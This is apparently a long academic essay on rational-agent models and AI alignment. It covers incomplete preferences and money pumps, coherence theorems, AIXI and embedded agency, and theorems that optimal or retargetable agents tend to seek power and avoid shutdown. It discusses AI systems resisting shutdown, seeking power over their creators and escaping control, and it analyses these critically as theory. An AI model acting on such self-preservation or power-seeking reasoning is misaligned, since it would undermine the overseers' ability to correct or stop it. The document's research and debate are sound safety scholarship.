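Even if the outcomes are fixed, an agent may have no preference between two of them. She may be indifferent, or she may have what philosophers call a *preferential gap*. Thornley distinguishes the two by adding a small bonus to one option. Someone who is indifferent between two pots of ten dollar bills will prefer either pot once it contains an eleventh. But someone choosing between a Fabergé egg and her long-lost wedding album may have no preference, and may still have none if the egg comes with a dollar. She can't be indifferent in both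 cases, because she would then have to be indifferent between the egg alone and the egg with the dollar, and she prefers the egg with the dollar.

Bales, Cohen and Handfield (2013), in *Decision theory for agents with incomplete preferences*, say that incomplete preferences are ubiquitous in ordinary life and complain that orthodox decision theory gives no guidance to people who have them. van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens (2025), in *Small amendment arguments*, work out the exact conditions under which small bonuses reveal a gap in someone's preferences, and conclude that they need not cast doubt on the possibility of rational choice.

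An agent with a preferential gap can lose money. Suppose she starts with the egg and a dollar (A+) and swaps them for the album (B), which she doesn't consider worse. She then swaps the album for the egg alone (A), which she doesn't consider worse than the album. Neither swap goes against her preferences, but she has lost a dollar.

This alone doesn't show that gaps are irrational, because her preferences also allow her to refuse either swap. Gustafsson therefore argues from several further premises:

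1. It is irrational to end up with A, knowing all the offers in advance, when one could have ended up with A+.
2. If a series of choices is irrational but the agent's beliefs and preferences are not, at least one of the choices is irrational.
3. Whether a choice is rational depends only on the options that it leaves open or closes off, and not on earlier ones that are gone (*decision-tree separability*).
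4. Whether a choice is rational doesn't depend on what the agent will in fact choose later.
5. Preferences that force an agent to be irrational in some possible situation are irrational in every situation.

The second swap isn't irrational under the third premise, because A+ is no longer available and she doesn't prefer B to A. The first two premises then imply that the first swap is irrational if she goes on to make the second, and the fourth implies that it is irrational even if she doesn't. She should therefore never give up A+ for a choice between A and B.

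This precaution saves her dollar, but Gustafsson constructs a longer series of offers in which it costs her one. Suppose she has the egg and $2, and that small payments don't close the gap between the egg and the album. She knows that she will get these offers in order, and that accepting one ends the series:

| Offer | What she ends up with if she accepts |
|---|---|
| First | the egg and $1 |
| Second | the egg alone |
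| Third | the album and $1 |
| Fourth | the album alone |

If she refuses all four offers, she keeps the egg and $2. At the fourth offer she might refuse, or she might accept and be left with the album alone. Refusing the third offer therefore risks leaving her with the album alone, which is worse than the album and $1 she would get by accepting. She doesn't prefer the other possible result, the egg and $2, to the album and $1, so the precaution requires her to accept the third offer. Accepting the second offer would therefore give her the egg alone, while refusing it would lead to the album and $1, and she might choose either. Refusing the first offer thus risks leaving her with the egg alone, so she has to accept the egg and $1. She ends up with a dollar less than if she had refused everything. Gustafsson concludes that the gap itself is irrational.

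### Refusing what is worse than an earlier option

Thornley replies that the agent can follow a simple policy of never choosing an option that is worse than one she has already turned down. After swapping A+ for B, she refuses to swap B for A. In the longer series, she will not accept the egg alone once she has refused the egg and $1, or the album alone once she has refused the album and $1. She can therefore refuse the first offer safely, and she ends up with either the album and $1 or the egg and $2.

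Thornley also proves that the policy never requires her to act against her preferences, provided that her strict preferences are transitive, she knows the offers in advance, and she can predict her own later choices. Suppose she has turned down X, the policy now forbids Y because Y is worse than X, and the only other option, Z, is worse than Y. Then Z is also worse than X. She would have foreseen that both remaining options were worse than X, so she would not have turned X down. In 2023, Sami Petersen formally stated a rule of this kind and proved that agents with incomplete preferences can use it to avoid such losses.

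The policy conflicts with decision-tree separability, because A+ influences the agent's second choice even though it is no longer available. Gustafsson regards the loss of A+ as a sunk cost that she should ignore. This objection would be serious if the policy made her give up something she wanted, but her preferences don't settle the choice between A and B, so she loses nothing by letting her past choice settle it. *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents* challenges separability itself, as an assumption that agents have no memory. Even if separability is a requirement of rationality, that doesn't show that engineers can't build a machine that remembers which options it turned down.

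Another objection is that the policy makes the agent's preferences complete in practice. Someone who gives up A+ for B and then keeps B behaves as she would if she preferred B to both A+ and A. The difference shows only over many separate occasions. She sometimes chooses A+ over B and sometimes B over A+, and her choices between A and B vary in the same way, but she always chooses A+ over A. To detect that her preferences are incomplete, an observer has to assume that both her preferences and the options stay the same across occasions.

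Uncertainty about future offers creates a more serious difficulty. We can represent an agent with gaps in its preferences as a committee whose members have different utility functions, and which prefers one option to another only if every member does. *Shape of Incomplete Preferences* describes how statisticians similarly represent beliefs with a set of probability distributions instead of one. Suppose a committee of two expects to be offered one of two equally likely trades. The first would give one member 3 units of utility and take 1 from the other, and the second would do the reverse. If each member vetoes the trade that hurts it, both get nothing. If they agree in advance to accept either trade, each has an expected gain of ½ × 3 − ½ × 1 = 1. They are then acting as though they maximized the sum of their utilities, which ranks every pair of options.

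This result is quite general. If the committee can also choose among its plans by lottery, any plan that no other plan beats for every member maximizes some weighted sum of their utilities. This may not hold without lotteries, for example if three plans give the two members 3 and 0, 0 and 3, and 1 and 1. Neither of the first two plans beats the third for both members. But if the weights add up to 1, the third plan's weighted sum is always 1, while one of the others always has a sum of at least 1.5. *Let's look for coherence theorems* formalizes the claim that any strategy other than maximizing utility could be strictly improved, and proves it false in general.

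An agent with gaps in its preferences may therefore look like an expected utility maximizer once it has settled on a plan, which supports the "as if" reading for the plan. But the agent's preferences don't determine the weights, so an observer who knows all its preferences still can't predict which utility function it will appear to maximize.

### Pressure on advanced AI

Many writers on AI risk have argued that advanced AI will maximize expected utility because any other agent is liable to choose *dominated* strategies, which are worse than some alternative in a way the agent cares about and better in none. They often cited "coherence theorems" for this claim. Thornley examined those theorems and found that none establishes it. Dominated strategies don't appear in von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem. The arguments about sure losses from bets restrict credences, not preferences. The complete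 class theorem concerns dominated policies, but it assumes that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive. Gustafsson's arguments for the three conditions other than completeness also assume completeness.

Shah replied with a small theorem. If an agent has a price for switching between any two possible worlds, and nobody can profit by leading it through a cycle of switches, then its preferences contain no cycles of three. But an agent with a price for every switch already has complete preferences. Shah accepted that there are no coherence theorems in Thornley's sense, though he found the definition odd. He thinks there are plausible arguments for expecting AI to pursue goals, but that they have to rest on something other than coherence theorems.

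The philosopher Adam Bales also concluded in 2023 that the argument from avoiding exploitation fails to show that advanced AI will act as if it maximized expected utility. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, defends the weaker conclusion that there may be pressure towards coherence even if no theorem guarantees it. An agent that notices it is wasting resources may correct itself, its designers may correct it, or less wasteful rivals may replace it.

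Such pressure is plausible, but its strength depends on the situations the agent actually meets. Gustafsson's fifth premise covers every possible situation because he is asking what rationality requires, whereas training and competition penalize only losses that occur. If a system would lose $1 in a pattern of offers that comes up once in a million decisions, removing the flaw saves an average of a millionth of a dollar per decision, and the extra computation could easily cost more. The pressure is also to avoid waste, and an agent can do that by remembering what it refused instead of completing its preferences.

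### Preferences and the reasons behind them

A complete and coherent set of preferences could still leave out much of what matters to people. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues criticize what they call the preferentist approach to AI alignment, which treats human values as preferences and alignment as satisfying them. They argue that people construct their preferences from values and reasons that a utility function doesn't record. For example, two shoppers may both prefer free-range eggs, one for the hens' sake and the other for the taste. If they learn that the farm mistreats its hens, only the first has a reason to change her mind, and a utility function fitted to their earlier purchases could not have predicted that difference.

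They also object that expected utility theory doesn't distinguish acceptable preferences from unacceptable ones, since a cruel person's preferences may be coherent. They propose instead that AI systems follow standards suited to their social roles, such as the role of a good assistant, and that the people affected negotiate and agree on those standards.

Utility may depend on anything, so a defender of the theory can include reasons and moral standards in the utility function. But someone first has to work out how much each reason counts and whether the reasons can be traded off at all, and the theory represents only the result of this work.

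### Weighing risks and deciding what to want

Expected utility maximization therefore passes the task test when the target is the capacity to weigh risks, but fails it when the target is the capacity to decide what one wants. Even a perfectly rational walker has to compare a certain nuisance with a chance of getting wet. But a perfect agent never has to work out how to rank the egg and the album, because completeness means it has a ranking from the start.

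For weighing risks, the ideal also passes the content test if someone specifies the outcomes before seeing the choices. An insurer that cares only about money can use it to find inconsistencies in its own decisions, and Allais's puzzle shows that it can fail to describe how people choose. It fails the cost test even here, because neither von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions nor Savage's account for the effort of comparing options.

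When the target is an advanced AI system, the result of the relaxation test depends on which conclusion is being tested. The conclusion that an agent will not pay for something it could have kept for free can hold without completeness, as Thornley's policy shows. The conclusion that a small enough reward will always decide a balanced choice does not, because an agent with a preferential gap between two options may still lack a preference after a dollar is added to one of them. This difference affects whether an AI system would resist being switched off. An agent with complete preferences is rarely exactly indifferent about when that happens, so it usually has some reason to influence the timing. Thornley has proposed training agents to have a preferential gap between any two futures in which they run for different lengths of time, so that they would have no such reason. Completeness is therefore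 not a harmless simplification in an argument that AI will resist shutdown because it maximizes expected utility.

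## AIXI and the agent that stands outside its world

An AI system can resist being switched off only if it has some idea that it runs on a machine with a switch. AIXI, the best-known formal model of a perfect AI system, does not treat its own workings as part of the world. Marcus Hutter introduced it in 2000 by combining decision theory with Solomonoff's theory of prediction. As Hutter explains in *Towards a Universal Theory of Artificial Intelligence Based on Algorithmic Probability*, decision theory covers how to act when the probabilities are known, and Solomonoff's theory covers how to predict when they aren't. AIXI predicts with the universal prior and takes the action with the highest expected reward.

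### Reading the formula from right to left

At each step k, AIXI takes an action a<sub>k</sub> and then receives a percept e<sub>k</sub>, which consists of an observation and a numerical reward r<sub>k</sub>. This continues until a final step m. AIXI chooses its action by the formula

a<sub>k</sub> = argmax<sub>a<sub>k</sub></sub> Σ<sub>e<sub>k</sub></sub> max<sub>a<sub>k+1</sub></sub> Σ<sub>e<sub>k+1</sub></sub> … max<sub>a<sub>m</sub></sub> Σ<sub>e<sub>m</sub></sub> (r<sub>k</sub> + … + r<sub>m</sub>) Σ<sub>q</sub> 2<sup>−ℓ(q)</sup>.

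The last sum covers every program q that outputs the percepts e<sub>1</sub> to e<sub>m</sub> given the actions a<sub>1</sub> to a<sub>m</sub> as input. Each program is a possible world, weighted by its length as in the universal prior. Programs that contradict what AIXI has already seen are excluded. The bracket is the total reward from now until the end. Each sum over percepts averages over what AIXI might see next, and each "max" assumes that AIXI will then take the best action given what it has seen.

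Suppose only two programs fit AIXI's experience, one two bits long and the other three. In both, pulling the left lever gives a reward of 1. Pulling the right lever gives no reward in the shorter program and 2 in the longer one. If AIXI has one pull left, the left lever scores (1/4 + 1/8) × 1 = 0.375 and the right lever 1/8 × 2 = 0.25, so it pulls left. If it has three pulls left, it should try the right lever first and switch to the left one if it gets no reward. This plan scores 1/4 × 2 + 1/8 × 6 = 1.25, while pulling left three times scores 1.125. AIXI therefore explores when it expects the information to add more to later rewards than it gives up by exploring, although the formula has no separate term for curiosity.

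AIXI is uncomputable because the universal prior is uncomputable. Hutter described a computable version that outperforms every agent whose program is at most l bits long and runs for at most t units of time, but its computing time grows in proportion to t × 2<sup>l</sup>. To outperform agents with 100-bit programs, it needs about 10<sup>30</sup> times as much computing time as they do, so the guarantee compares agents with very unequal resources. *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012) calls AIXI a mathematical "solution" of the AI problem, but describes it as "more a theory or formal definition rather than an algorithm".

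### Actions that arrive from nowhere

*Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) describes AIXI as a Cartesian dualist, after Descartes, who held that mind and body are separate. AIXI resembles a person playing a video game, who watches a screen and presses buttons but doesn't believe the game is running her mind. Nothing in AIXI's world can change the rule it uses to choose its actions.

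This assumption matters when an agent can damage its own hardware. Suppose a robot follows the formula and has ten days left. Each day it picks one of two parcels, one worth 10 points and the other worth nothing, and it can work out which is which. On the first morning it can draw extra power, which earns 2 more points but overheats its computer, so it picks parcels at random from the second day on. Drawing the power earns 2 + 10 + 9 × 5 = 57 points on average, and not drawing it earns 100.

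In the most natural program for the robot's world, physics runs as usual except that the robot's movements come from the list of actions. The computer overheats in this program too, but the actions keep arriving, and the formula assumes they will be the best ones. The robot therefore expects 102 points and draws the power. *Intuitive Explanation of AIXI* gives a blunter example, in which AIXI drops an anvil on itself.

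Defenders of AIXI reply that other programs in the mixture represent damage as the agent's commands no longer affecting the world. If the robot overheats briefly and recovers, these programs gain weight, and the robot learns to stay cool. Similarly, many people who believed that their minds were separate from their bodies still avoided blows to the head. This reply is reasonable for damage that can occur in mild forms, but it helps less with an accident that has no milder form, because the robot would have to survive the first one to learn from it.

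### Alexei and Emmy

In *Embedded Agency* (2019), Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant argue that separating the agent from the world removes most of what they want to understand. They contrast Alexei, who plays a video game and can hold every possible game in his head, with Emmy, who "is playing real life" and is part of the world she wants to change. AIXI is a good theory of Alexei, but Emmy has no fixed channel between herself and the world, is smaller than the world, can reason about and alter herself, and is made of the same stuff as everything else. Demski and Garrabrant divide the resulting problems into four overlapping areas.

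| Area | Why AIXI escapes the problem | What an embedded agent has to work out |
|---|---|---|
| Decision theory | It can feed every possible action into a program and compare the results | What would have followed from actions it doesn't take |
| Embedded world-models | It considers every computable world in full detail | How to learn when no hypothesis it can store is exactly true |
| Robust delegation | It never changes or needs a successor | How to improve itself, or build something smarter, without losing its goals |
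| Subsystem alignment | It has no parts | How to search for solutions without creating a part that pursues other goals |

By the task test, AIXI is therefore a reasonable model of learning an unfamiliar game, since even a perfect player has to find out what each action does. It fails as a model of looking after or improving oneself.

The first area is about imagining what another choice would bring. People rarely have trouble with this, but Demski and Garrabrant use a choice between a $5 bill and a $10 bill to show how a machine might. An agent that can predict its own behaviour may be certain that it will take the $5. The expected value of taking the $10 is then undefined, because calculating it means dividing by the probability of taking the $10, which is zero.

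An agent that relies on proofs can do worse. Suppose it looks for a proof of the sentence "if I take the $5, I get $5, and if I take the $10, I get nothing". If it finds one, it takes the $5, and otherwise it takes the $10. Finding a proof would make the sentence true, because the agent would take the $5 and the part about the $10 would then have a false condition, which logicians count as making an "if" statement true. Löb's theorem, a 1955 result in logic, states that if one can prove that a proof of a sentence would make it true, one can prove the sentence. So the proof exists, and an agent that searches long enough finds it and takes the $5.

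Uncertainty about the hardware doesn't reliably help. Suppose an agent would take the right path instead of the left only if a cosmic ray had damaged its circuits. It will expect the right path to go badly, because taking it would mean the agent was malfunctioning. It may then keep taking the left path for that reason alone, however good the right path is.

### From complaints to theorems

Defenders of AIXI object that many criticisms of it are too informal to assess. One criticism is that AIXI would learn physics, conclude that the computer it runs on already determines its actions, and stop expecting its choices to matter. But the programs AIXI uses to model its environment take its actions as input, so AIXI never has to explain where those actions come from. Defenders concede that the original model doesn't help explain self-improvement. They argue that the failures of a formally defined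 model are still worth studying, because seeing exactly where it fails shows what an embedded agent would need.

Wyeth and Hutter examine the most direct repair to AIXI, which they call joint AIXI. It treats actions and percepts as one sequence and uses the universal prior to predict all of it, including its own actions. Researchers had usually assumed, without proof, that this would fail. Wyeth and Hutter consider a world in which the agent outputs a bit and the next percept is the same bit. They prove that for some sequences of actions, joint AIXI's confidence that the next percept will match its action keeps falling below a fixed level short of certainty.

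These sequences are uncomputable, and the failure depends on programs in the universal prior that stop producing output, making the predictions add up to less than 1. Rescaling the predictions to add up to 1 lets joint AIXI learn every deterministic world that never stops producing percepts. Wyeth and Hutter doubt that rescaling also works in worlds that involve chance, and they don't know whether joint AIXI would ever choose one of the uncomputable sequences. The proven failure is narrower than the one critics had assumed, and it doesn't concern damage.

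Programs that stop producing output are relevant to damage, because some theorists interpret the missing probability as the agent's chance of dying. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, give an example in which action 1 gives 1 point, while action 2 gives 2 points but has a 50 percent chance of ending the agent's experience. The reward at step t is multiplied by 2<sup>−t</sup>. Always taking action 1 is worth 1, and always taking action 2 only 2/3, because the standard formula counts the lost future as zero.

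Subtracting 2 from every reward would not change how an immortal agent ranks its options. Here, the subtraction makes action 1 worth −1 and action 2 worth 0, so the agent now prefers action 2, which risks death. Earlier work had found that agents whose rewards are all negative become suicidal. AIXI can therefore represent its own end, but only as a by-product of including silent programs, and whether it prefers to survive depends on where zero falls on the reward scale.

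Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that the agent dies when a program stops producing output. They propose treating the missing probability as ignorance about what comes next. They also replace the sum of rewards with a much wider class of utility functions over whole histories, partly because a reward maximizer might seek power over its creators whatever rewards they chose. This lets designers adjust AIXI's goals, but AIXI still pursues them from outside its world.

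### Putting the agent back in

Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring's 2012 work went furthest in placing the agent inside its world. In their most extreme model, the agent is a string of bits in the memory of the machine that runs the world, and the world can rewrite it like any other string. The model keeps a measure of success and a range of possible worlds to average over, so a designer can ask which string would do best. Like bounded optimality, it defines what makes a program best but doesn't describe such a program. Wyeth and Hutter grant that the model seems to capture all the problems of embeddedness, but they doubt that a model with so few assumptions is a useful theory of intelligence.

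Other researchers kept more of AIXI and tried to make it fit inside its own hypotheses. The original AIXI does not fit because its hypotheses are programs and no program can compute AIXI. A group at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) gave the agent and its possible worlds access to the same *reflective oracle*. This imaginary device answers questions about what programs will probably output, including programs that consult the oracle, and avoids paradoxes by answering some questions at random. Two agents with such an oracle can model each other. Wyeth and Hutter think highly of this approach, partly because a program can approximate one such oracle ever more closely. But the agents still have unlimited computing power, so it is unclear what the model implies about self-improvement.

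*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) extends this work with an agent whose hypotheses are whole universes that include the agent itself. The agent predicts its own actions as well as its percepts, so it treats what it is about to do as evidence about everything else, including other agents that resemble it.

Suppose two copies of a program play a prisoner's dilemma in which each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. A copy that thinks the other will make the same choice with probability p expects 3p points from cooperating and 5 − 4p from defecting, so it should cooperate if p is above 5/7. An agent that treats its choice as coming from outside the world sees no link between that choice and the other copy's, so it always defects.

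Meulemans and colleagues also prove that every universal prior makes some links of this kind. Describing two unrelated agents of 1,000 bits each takes about 2,000 bits, while describing the same agent twice takes little more than 1,000, so the prior gives far more weight to universes with similar agents.

Meulemans and colleagues' agent keeps much of the original idealization. It is uncomputable, and its predictions of other agents depend on all of them sharing one oracle, which determines in advance how their expectations fit together. They leave open how an agent could safely change its own decision procedure or goals, which is the central problem of robust delegation.

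Treating actions as evidence also brings back a version of the five-and-ten problem. If an agent believes that any departure from its usual behaviour would be a sign that it lives in a bad universe, it never departs and so never finds out that it was wrong. Meulemans and colleagues prove that for any deterministic policy and environment, there are beliefs that make that policy look best. AIXI can also fall into such traps, but only if it believes that the action would cause something terrible, whereas the embedded agent need only believe that the action would be evidence of something terrible.

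### Solving the problem with unlimited computing first

Much of this work follows a method that Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI have defended, in which researchers first ask how they would solve a problem with unlimited computing power. A researcher who couldn't write the program even then is confused about the problem, and faster computers won't help.

Yudkowsky illustrates this with chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that a famous chess-playing automaton must have a person inside. He reasoned that a machine could do arithmetic, where each step follows necessarily from the last, but could not play chess, where no move follows necessarily from another. By 1950 Shannon knew how a machine with unlimited time would play, so he knew what his estimates of positions were meant to approximate.

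Assuming unlimited computing is useful only if the problem remains under that assumption. Looking ahead in chess meets this condition, and so does the five-and-ten problem, which arises precisely because the agent searches for long enough. The assumption is therefore a sensible first step in decision theory. But part of Emmy's difficulty is that she is smaller than her world and has to use rough models of it. With unlimited memory, she would have no reason to use a rough model, and studying her could not show how to choose one, so the assumption is a poor first step for studying embedded world-models.

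### Momentum or fitness

Some researchers doubted that a precise theory of rationality was possible. In September 2018, Ngo used the name "realism about rationality" for a mindset in which "reasoning and intelligence are more like momentum than like fitness" (quoted in *Something like realism about rationality*). Momentum is mass times velocity, and physicists can prove things about it. Evolutionary fitness is just as useful a concept, but no biologist can write a short equation for an animal's fitness in terms of its traits. If intelligence is like fitness, the idea of a perfectly rational agent may make no more sense than that of a perfectly fit animal.

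One reply was that a theory of intelligence could follow the example of fitness. Biologists can't calculate fitness from first principles, but they use it to explain why living things are the way they are, and a theory that did as much for intelligence would be worth having. A sceptic answered that engineering needs more precision. A programmer who writes "x + y" can ignore the circuits that do the addition, so programmers can build on each other's work through many layers. A rough theory supports only conclusions a few steps away, such as the warning that overusing antibiotics breeds resistant bacteria.

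The sceptic's standard seems right for anyone who hopes to derive a safe design from a theory of rationality, but it is too strict for someone who wants the theory to reveal a danger, since the warning about antibiotics was useful. The participants also disagreed about what they were disputing, and one defender of the research thought its value hardly depended on the realism question.

### Mathematics, science or neither

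The dispute resumed in August 2025, when Altair (2025) argued in *Agent foundations* that research on the nature of agents is neither mathematics nor science. Unlike mathematics, it has to concern something real, but he found it hard to see how experiments would be relevant to his work. The powerful agents he wanted to understand did not exist yet, and he thought researchers lacked understanding rather than data. He took the theory of computation as his example. Alan Turing worked out what computers could do in 1936 without running experiments, and theorists understood much about quantum computers before anyone built one.

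An anonymous critic replied that people and current AI systems already behave like agents in some respects and not in others, and that a theory covering neither people nor current systems would give us no reason to trust it about future machines. The critic also suspected that computation is unusually easy to formalize, and argued that people remember the elegant mathematics that turned out to be useful and forget the rest. Another commenter doubted the historical account, since Turing's paper answered a question in pure logic and his work on actual machines came later.

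Altair answered that he constantly worries about whether his assumptions match reality, and that he will look for concrete applications once he has a theory that makes strong claims. After more than three years of work he didn't have such a theory, and he expected it might take a few more. This is a reasonable defence of not running experiments yet, but it leaves outsiders unable to tell slow progress from no progress. Another commenter made the same complaint by comparing the field to string theory.

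*Agent foundations paradigmatizing in math and science* offers a different defence. It argues that humanity cannot learn by trial and error from a superintelligent system that has escaped control, so researchers must get their models right in advance, and that thought experiments are a quick way to find the right definitions. If such a system is possible, the need is urgent, but urgency doesn't make thought experiments more reliable. The post also rejects several existing definitions of an agent, including the utility maximizer, and proposes another, which suggests that thought experiments have settled little so far.

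Wyeth thought of language models as approximate Solomonoff inductors, so he expected them to predict the output of random programs reasonably well without special training. He reported that they do, but called the evidence very loose. Any learner approximates some universal prior, so the result counts as evidence only because the test fixed a particular source of data.

Ngo joined the discussion to say that he had changed his position dramatically and now endorsed something very close to the realism he had once criticized. Years earlier, someone had told him that the astronomers who insisted on circular orbits were wrong, but that their successors found the laws of planetary motion. He had replied that people who study happiness or successful companies make progress by experiment instead. Now he thought that even sociology and ethics should be treated much more like physics. He gave no argument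 for the change there, so his comment is mainly evidence that a leading sceptic no longer finds his old doubts convincing.

Mateusz Bagiński suggested that agents might turn out to resemble the complex systems biologists study more than they resemble computation. His example was Kleiber's law, by which an animal 16 times as heavy as another uses only about 8 times as much energy. Geoffrey West and colleagues derived the law mathematically from how branching networks supply a body, but they knew what to derive because biologists had already measured the animals.

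## What trained AI systems show about the utility-maximizer model

Researchers can now test the model of an agent that maximizes expected utility against trained AI systems, much as West and colleagues could compare their derivation of Kleiber's law with measurements of real animals. People use the model to describe a system's choices (the "as if" reading), to explain those choices by goals inside the system (the realist reading), and to predict what more capable systems will do, for example that they will resist shutdown. Evidence that the model works for one of these uses may have no bearing on the other two.

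### Counting the goals that favour staying on

In 2008 Steve Omohundro argued that AI systems with very different goals would take many of the same intermediate steps, such as staying in operation and gaining resources. Researchers call this idea *instrumental convergence*. *Instrumental Convergence*, a page on the website If Anyone Builds It, compares these steps to refueling, which almost all drivers do whatever their destination. If the comparison holds, an AI's intermediate goals are easier to forecast than its final ones.

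In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) turned part of this argument into mathematics. Their agent moves among finitely many states and collects a reward in each state it visits. Suppose a robot can switch itself off permanently or go through a one-way door into a hall. From the hall it can enter the kitchen or the garden, where it stays for good. If the robot maximizes its average reward over an unlimited future, only its final state matters. Let the three possible final states be worth 10, 5 and 0 points in some order.

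| Off | Kitchen | Garden | Best place | Worst place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | off | garden |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | off | kitchen |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | kitchen | garden |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | kitchen | off |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | garden | kitchen |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | garden | off |

Switching itself off is the robot's best choice in two of the six cases, and going through the door is best in the other four. With 99 rooms behind the door, switching off would be best in one case in a hundred.

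Turner and colleagues proved a general version. Suppose the long-run outcomes open to the agent after one choice include a match for every outcome open to it after another, and the agent can reach each set only through that choice. Then for any reward function, at least as many rearrangements of its rewards among the states favour the first choice as favour the second. This is what "most reward functions" means in their theorem. Models of this kind often represent shutdown as a single state that leads nowhere else, so most reward functions favour avoiding shutdown.

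They also defined the *power* of a state as the reward that an optimal agent can expect from then on, averaged over a range of reward functions:

Power(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V\*(s, γ) − R(s)].

V\* is the highest total reward available from state s, with each later step counting γ times as much as the one before. R(s) is the reward for s itself, which the agent can no longer affect. The fraction in front keeps the total from growing without limit. If every state's reward is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 1, being off has a power of 1/2, the average of one such number, and the hall has a power of 2/3, the average of the larger of two.

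The result depends on the robot giving weight to future rewards. If it maximizes only its next reward, being off is better than being in the hall in half of the rearrangements and worse in the other half. Turner and colleagues also describe an environment in which seeking power is not optimal for most reward functions. This can happen because power is an average, so large gains under a few reward functions can raise it, while the theorem counts all reward functions equally.

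### Dropping the assumption of optimality

No real system acts optimally in a complicated environment, so the relaxation test is whether the forecast still holds when agents make mistakes. In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, Turner and Tadepalli (2022) showed that it does. They call a decision-maker *retargetable* if rearranging its settings, such as the rewards in the table, can redirect it from one set of outcomes to a larger one. If each setting that leads to the smaller set can be matched with n settings that lead to the larger set, with no overlap between matches, then at least n times as many settings lead to the larger set.

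In each case in the table where being off is best, swapping the rewards for off and the kitchen makes the kitchen best, and swapping those for off and the garden makes the garden best. But a robot that always goes to the worst place also ends up behind the door in four cases out of six, and one that picks a place at random does so two thirds of the time. Any rule that responds only to the rewards, and not to which place carries them, gives this figure when averaged over the six cases, because it treats the three places alike. A robot that always switches itself off is an exception, and it isn't retargetable because no change to the rewards can redirect it.

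The forecast passes this relaxation test easily, for much the same reason that Becker's random consumers bought less when the price rose. The tendency comes from the number of available outcomes, not from skilful choice. So if an AI system avoids shutdown, that is weak evidence that it maximizes utility, because a utility minimizer would tend to do the same.

Ability also matters because a system that can't reach an outcome can't be redirected towards it. Turner and Tadepalli illustrate this with Montezuma's Revenge, a video game in which the player collects keys and swords in a series of deadly rooms. DQN, a learning program from 2015, explores too poorly to leave the first room, whatever the rewards. Go-Explore, from 2021, explores much better, so changing the value of a sword could send it to another room. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that better training methods will generally be more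 retargetable, and that trained systems will start to seek power in the real world once they are capable enough.

The forecast is more likely to fail when we change what the rewards depend on. The game's player has five possible first moves, and we can suppose it dies unless it climbs down a ladder. If the rewards depend on the final outcome, most rearrangements of them favour climbing down, because a living player can reach far more outcomes. If they depend on the first move, climbing down is best in only one rearrangement in five, so most players die at once. As with the traveller's circular trip, the prediction depends on what we allow the agent's utility to depend on. A system whose utility depends on how it acts, and not only on results, need not show the predicted tendency.

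### From reward functions to trained systems

Turner came to doubt the model behind his theorems. He told the podcast AXRP (2021) that maximizing an objective seemed "an unnatural or improper frame" for producing the properties people want from advanced AI. The 2022 paper adds that reward changes a network during training, and that the trained network need not pursue reward. Turner later called treating reward functions as goals a misconception, and wrote that it had led him to misdirect thousands of hours into proving power-seeking theorems.

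He also rejects the step from "most possible systems do this" to "training will produce a system that does this". The same reasoning fails for ordinary learning. Suppose a network learns a yes-or-no function of seven inputs from 64 of the 128 possible cases. About 1.8 × 10<sup>19</sup> functions fit those examples, and only one of them is right about all the other cases. If training were equally likely to produce any of these functions, networks would almost never generalize. They often do, because training favours some functions over others. The theorems remain true, but forecasting what trained systems will do also requires an account of which goals training favours.

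Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, makes a similar point about people. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Someone with those values swapped would prefer robbery, but it doesn't follow that he could easily have become that person. Adding blackmail and murder to the options increases the number of rearrangements that favour a crime without making him any more likely to commit one.

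His Dreamland example shows how much the count depends on the modeller. Suppose the robot's designers replace its off state with a dormitory of 98 beds, where it can lie in any bed but can never leave. With two rooms behind the other door, a bed is the best place in 98 percent of the rearrangements. If the theorem predicted behaviour, designers could make the robot harmless by building a dormitory. It is more plausible that a sensible robot would regard all the beds as much the same. In that case, the number of states doesn't predict behaviour, and the argument that the robot will avoid the off switch loses its support too. Someone would have to justify a division of the world into states before counting them, which Savage could not do for his small worlds.

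Thorstad also separates three claims that people often conflate: that power may help agents achieve many goals, that agents may pursue it, and that they may pursue it far enough to disempower humanity permanently. Money would help him with many of his goals, he says, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness and other people's welfare. The theorems mainly support the first claim. Turner and colleagues only conjectured that optimal agents will gather resources at others' expense.

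Thorstad expects capable systems to have scruples too. He asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, whether it would give everyone tumours in order to cure cancer faster, and it refused, giving sensible moral reasons. This is better evidence of what the model could explain than of what it would do. *training agents on the aftermath of their actions*, a post on the forum LessWrong, suggests that AI agents in recent incidents knew the consequences of their actions, but that this knowledge did not constrain their choices. Such a system would fit neither Thorstad's expectation nor the model of an agent that weighs every outcome by its utility.

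In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow asks what an agent would do if its desires were random. In one of his models, each possible world gets an independent score from the same bell curve. When choosing between two acts, such an agent is equally likely to favour either. Among three or more, it tends to favour acts that leave less to chance, because averaging over several possible results pulls an act's expected score towards the middle. For example, if one act has a certain result and two others each have four equally likely results, with no result in common, the certain act is best about 40 percent of the time rather than a third of the time.

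Gallow also finds biases towards preserving one's desires and towards acts that leave more choices for later, but none towards self-improvement or acquiring resources. This may partly reflect what his models include, since resources are useful mainly for what they make possible at later choices, and a model of a single choice can't show that value. He concludes that the biases at best weakly support the view that superintelligent machines would probably cause an existential catastrophe. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, reaches a compatible conclusion with another formal model. He finds "at least an element of truth" in the claim that power is useful for most goals, but doubts how much it predicts.

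### Fitting utilities to language models' answers

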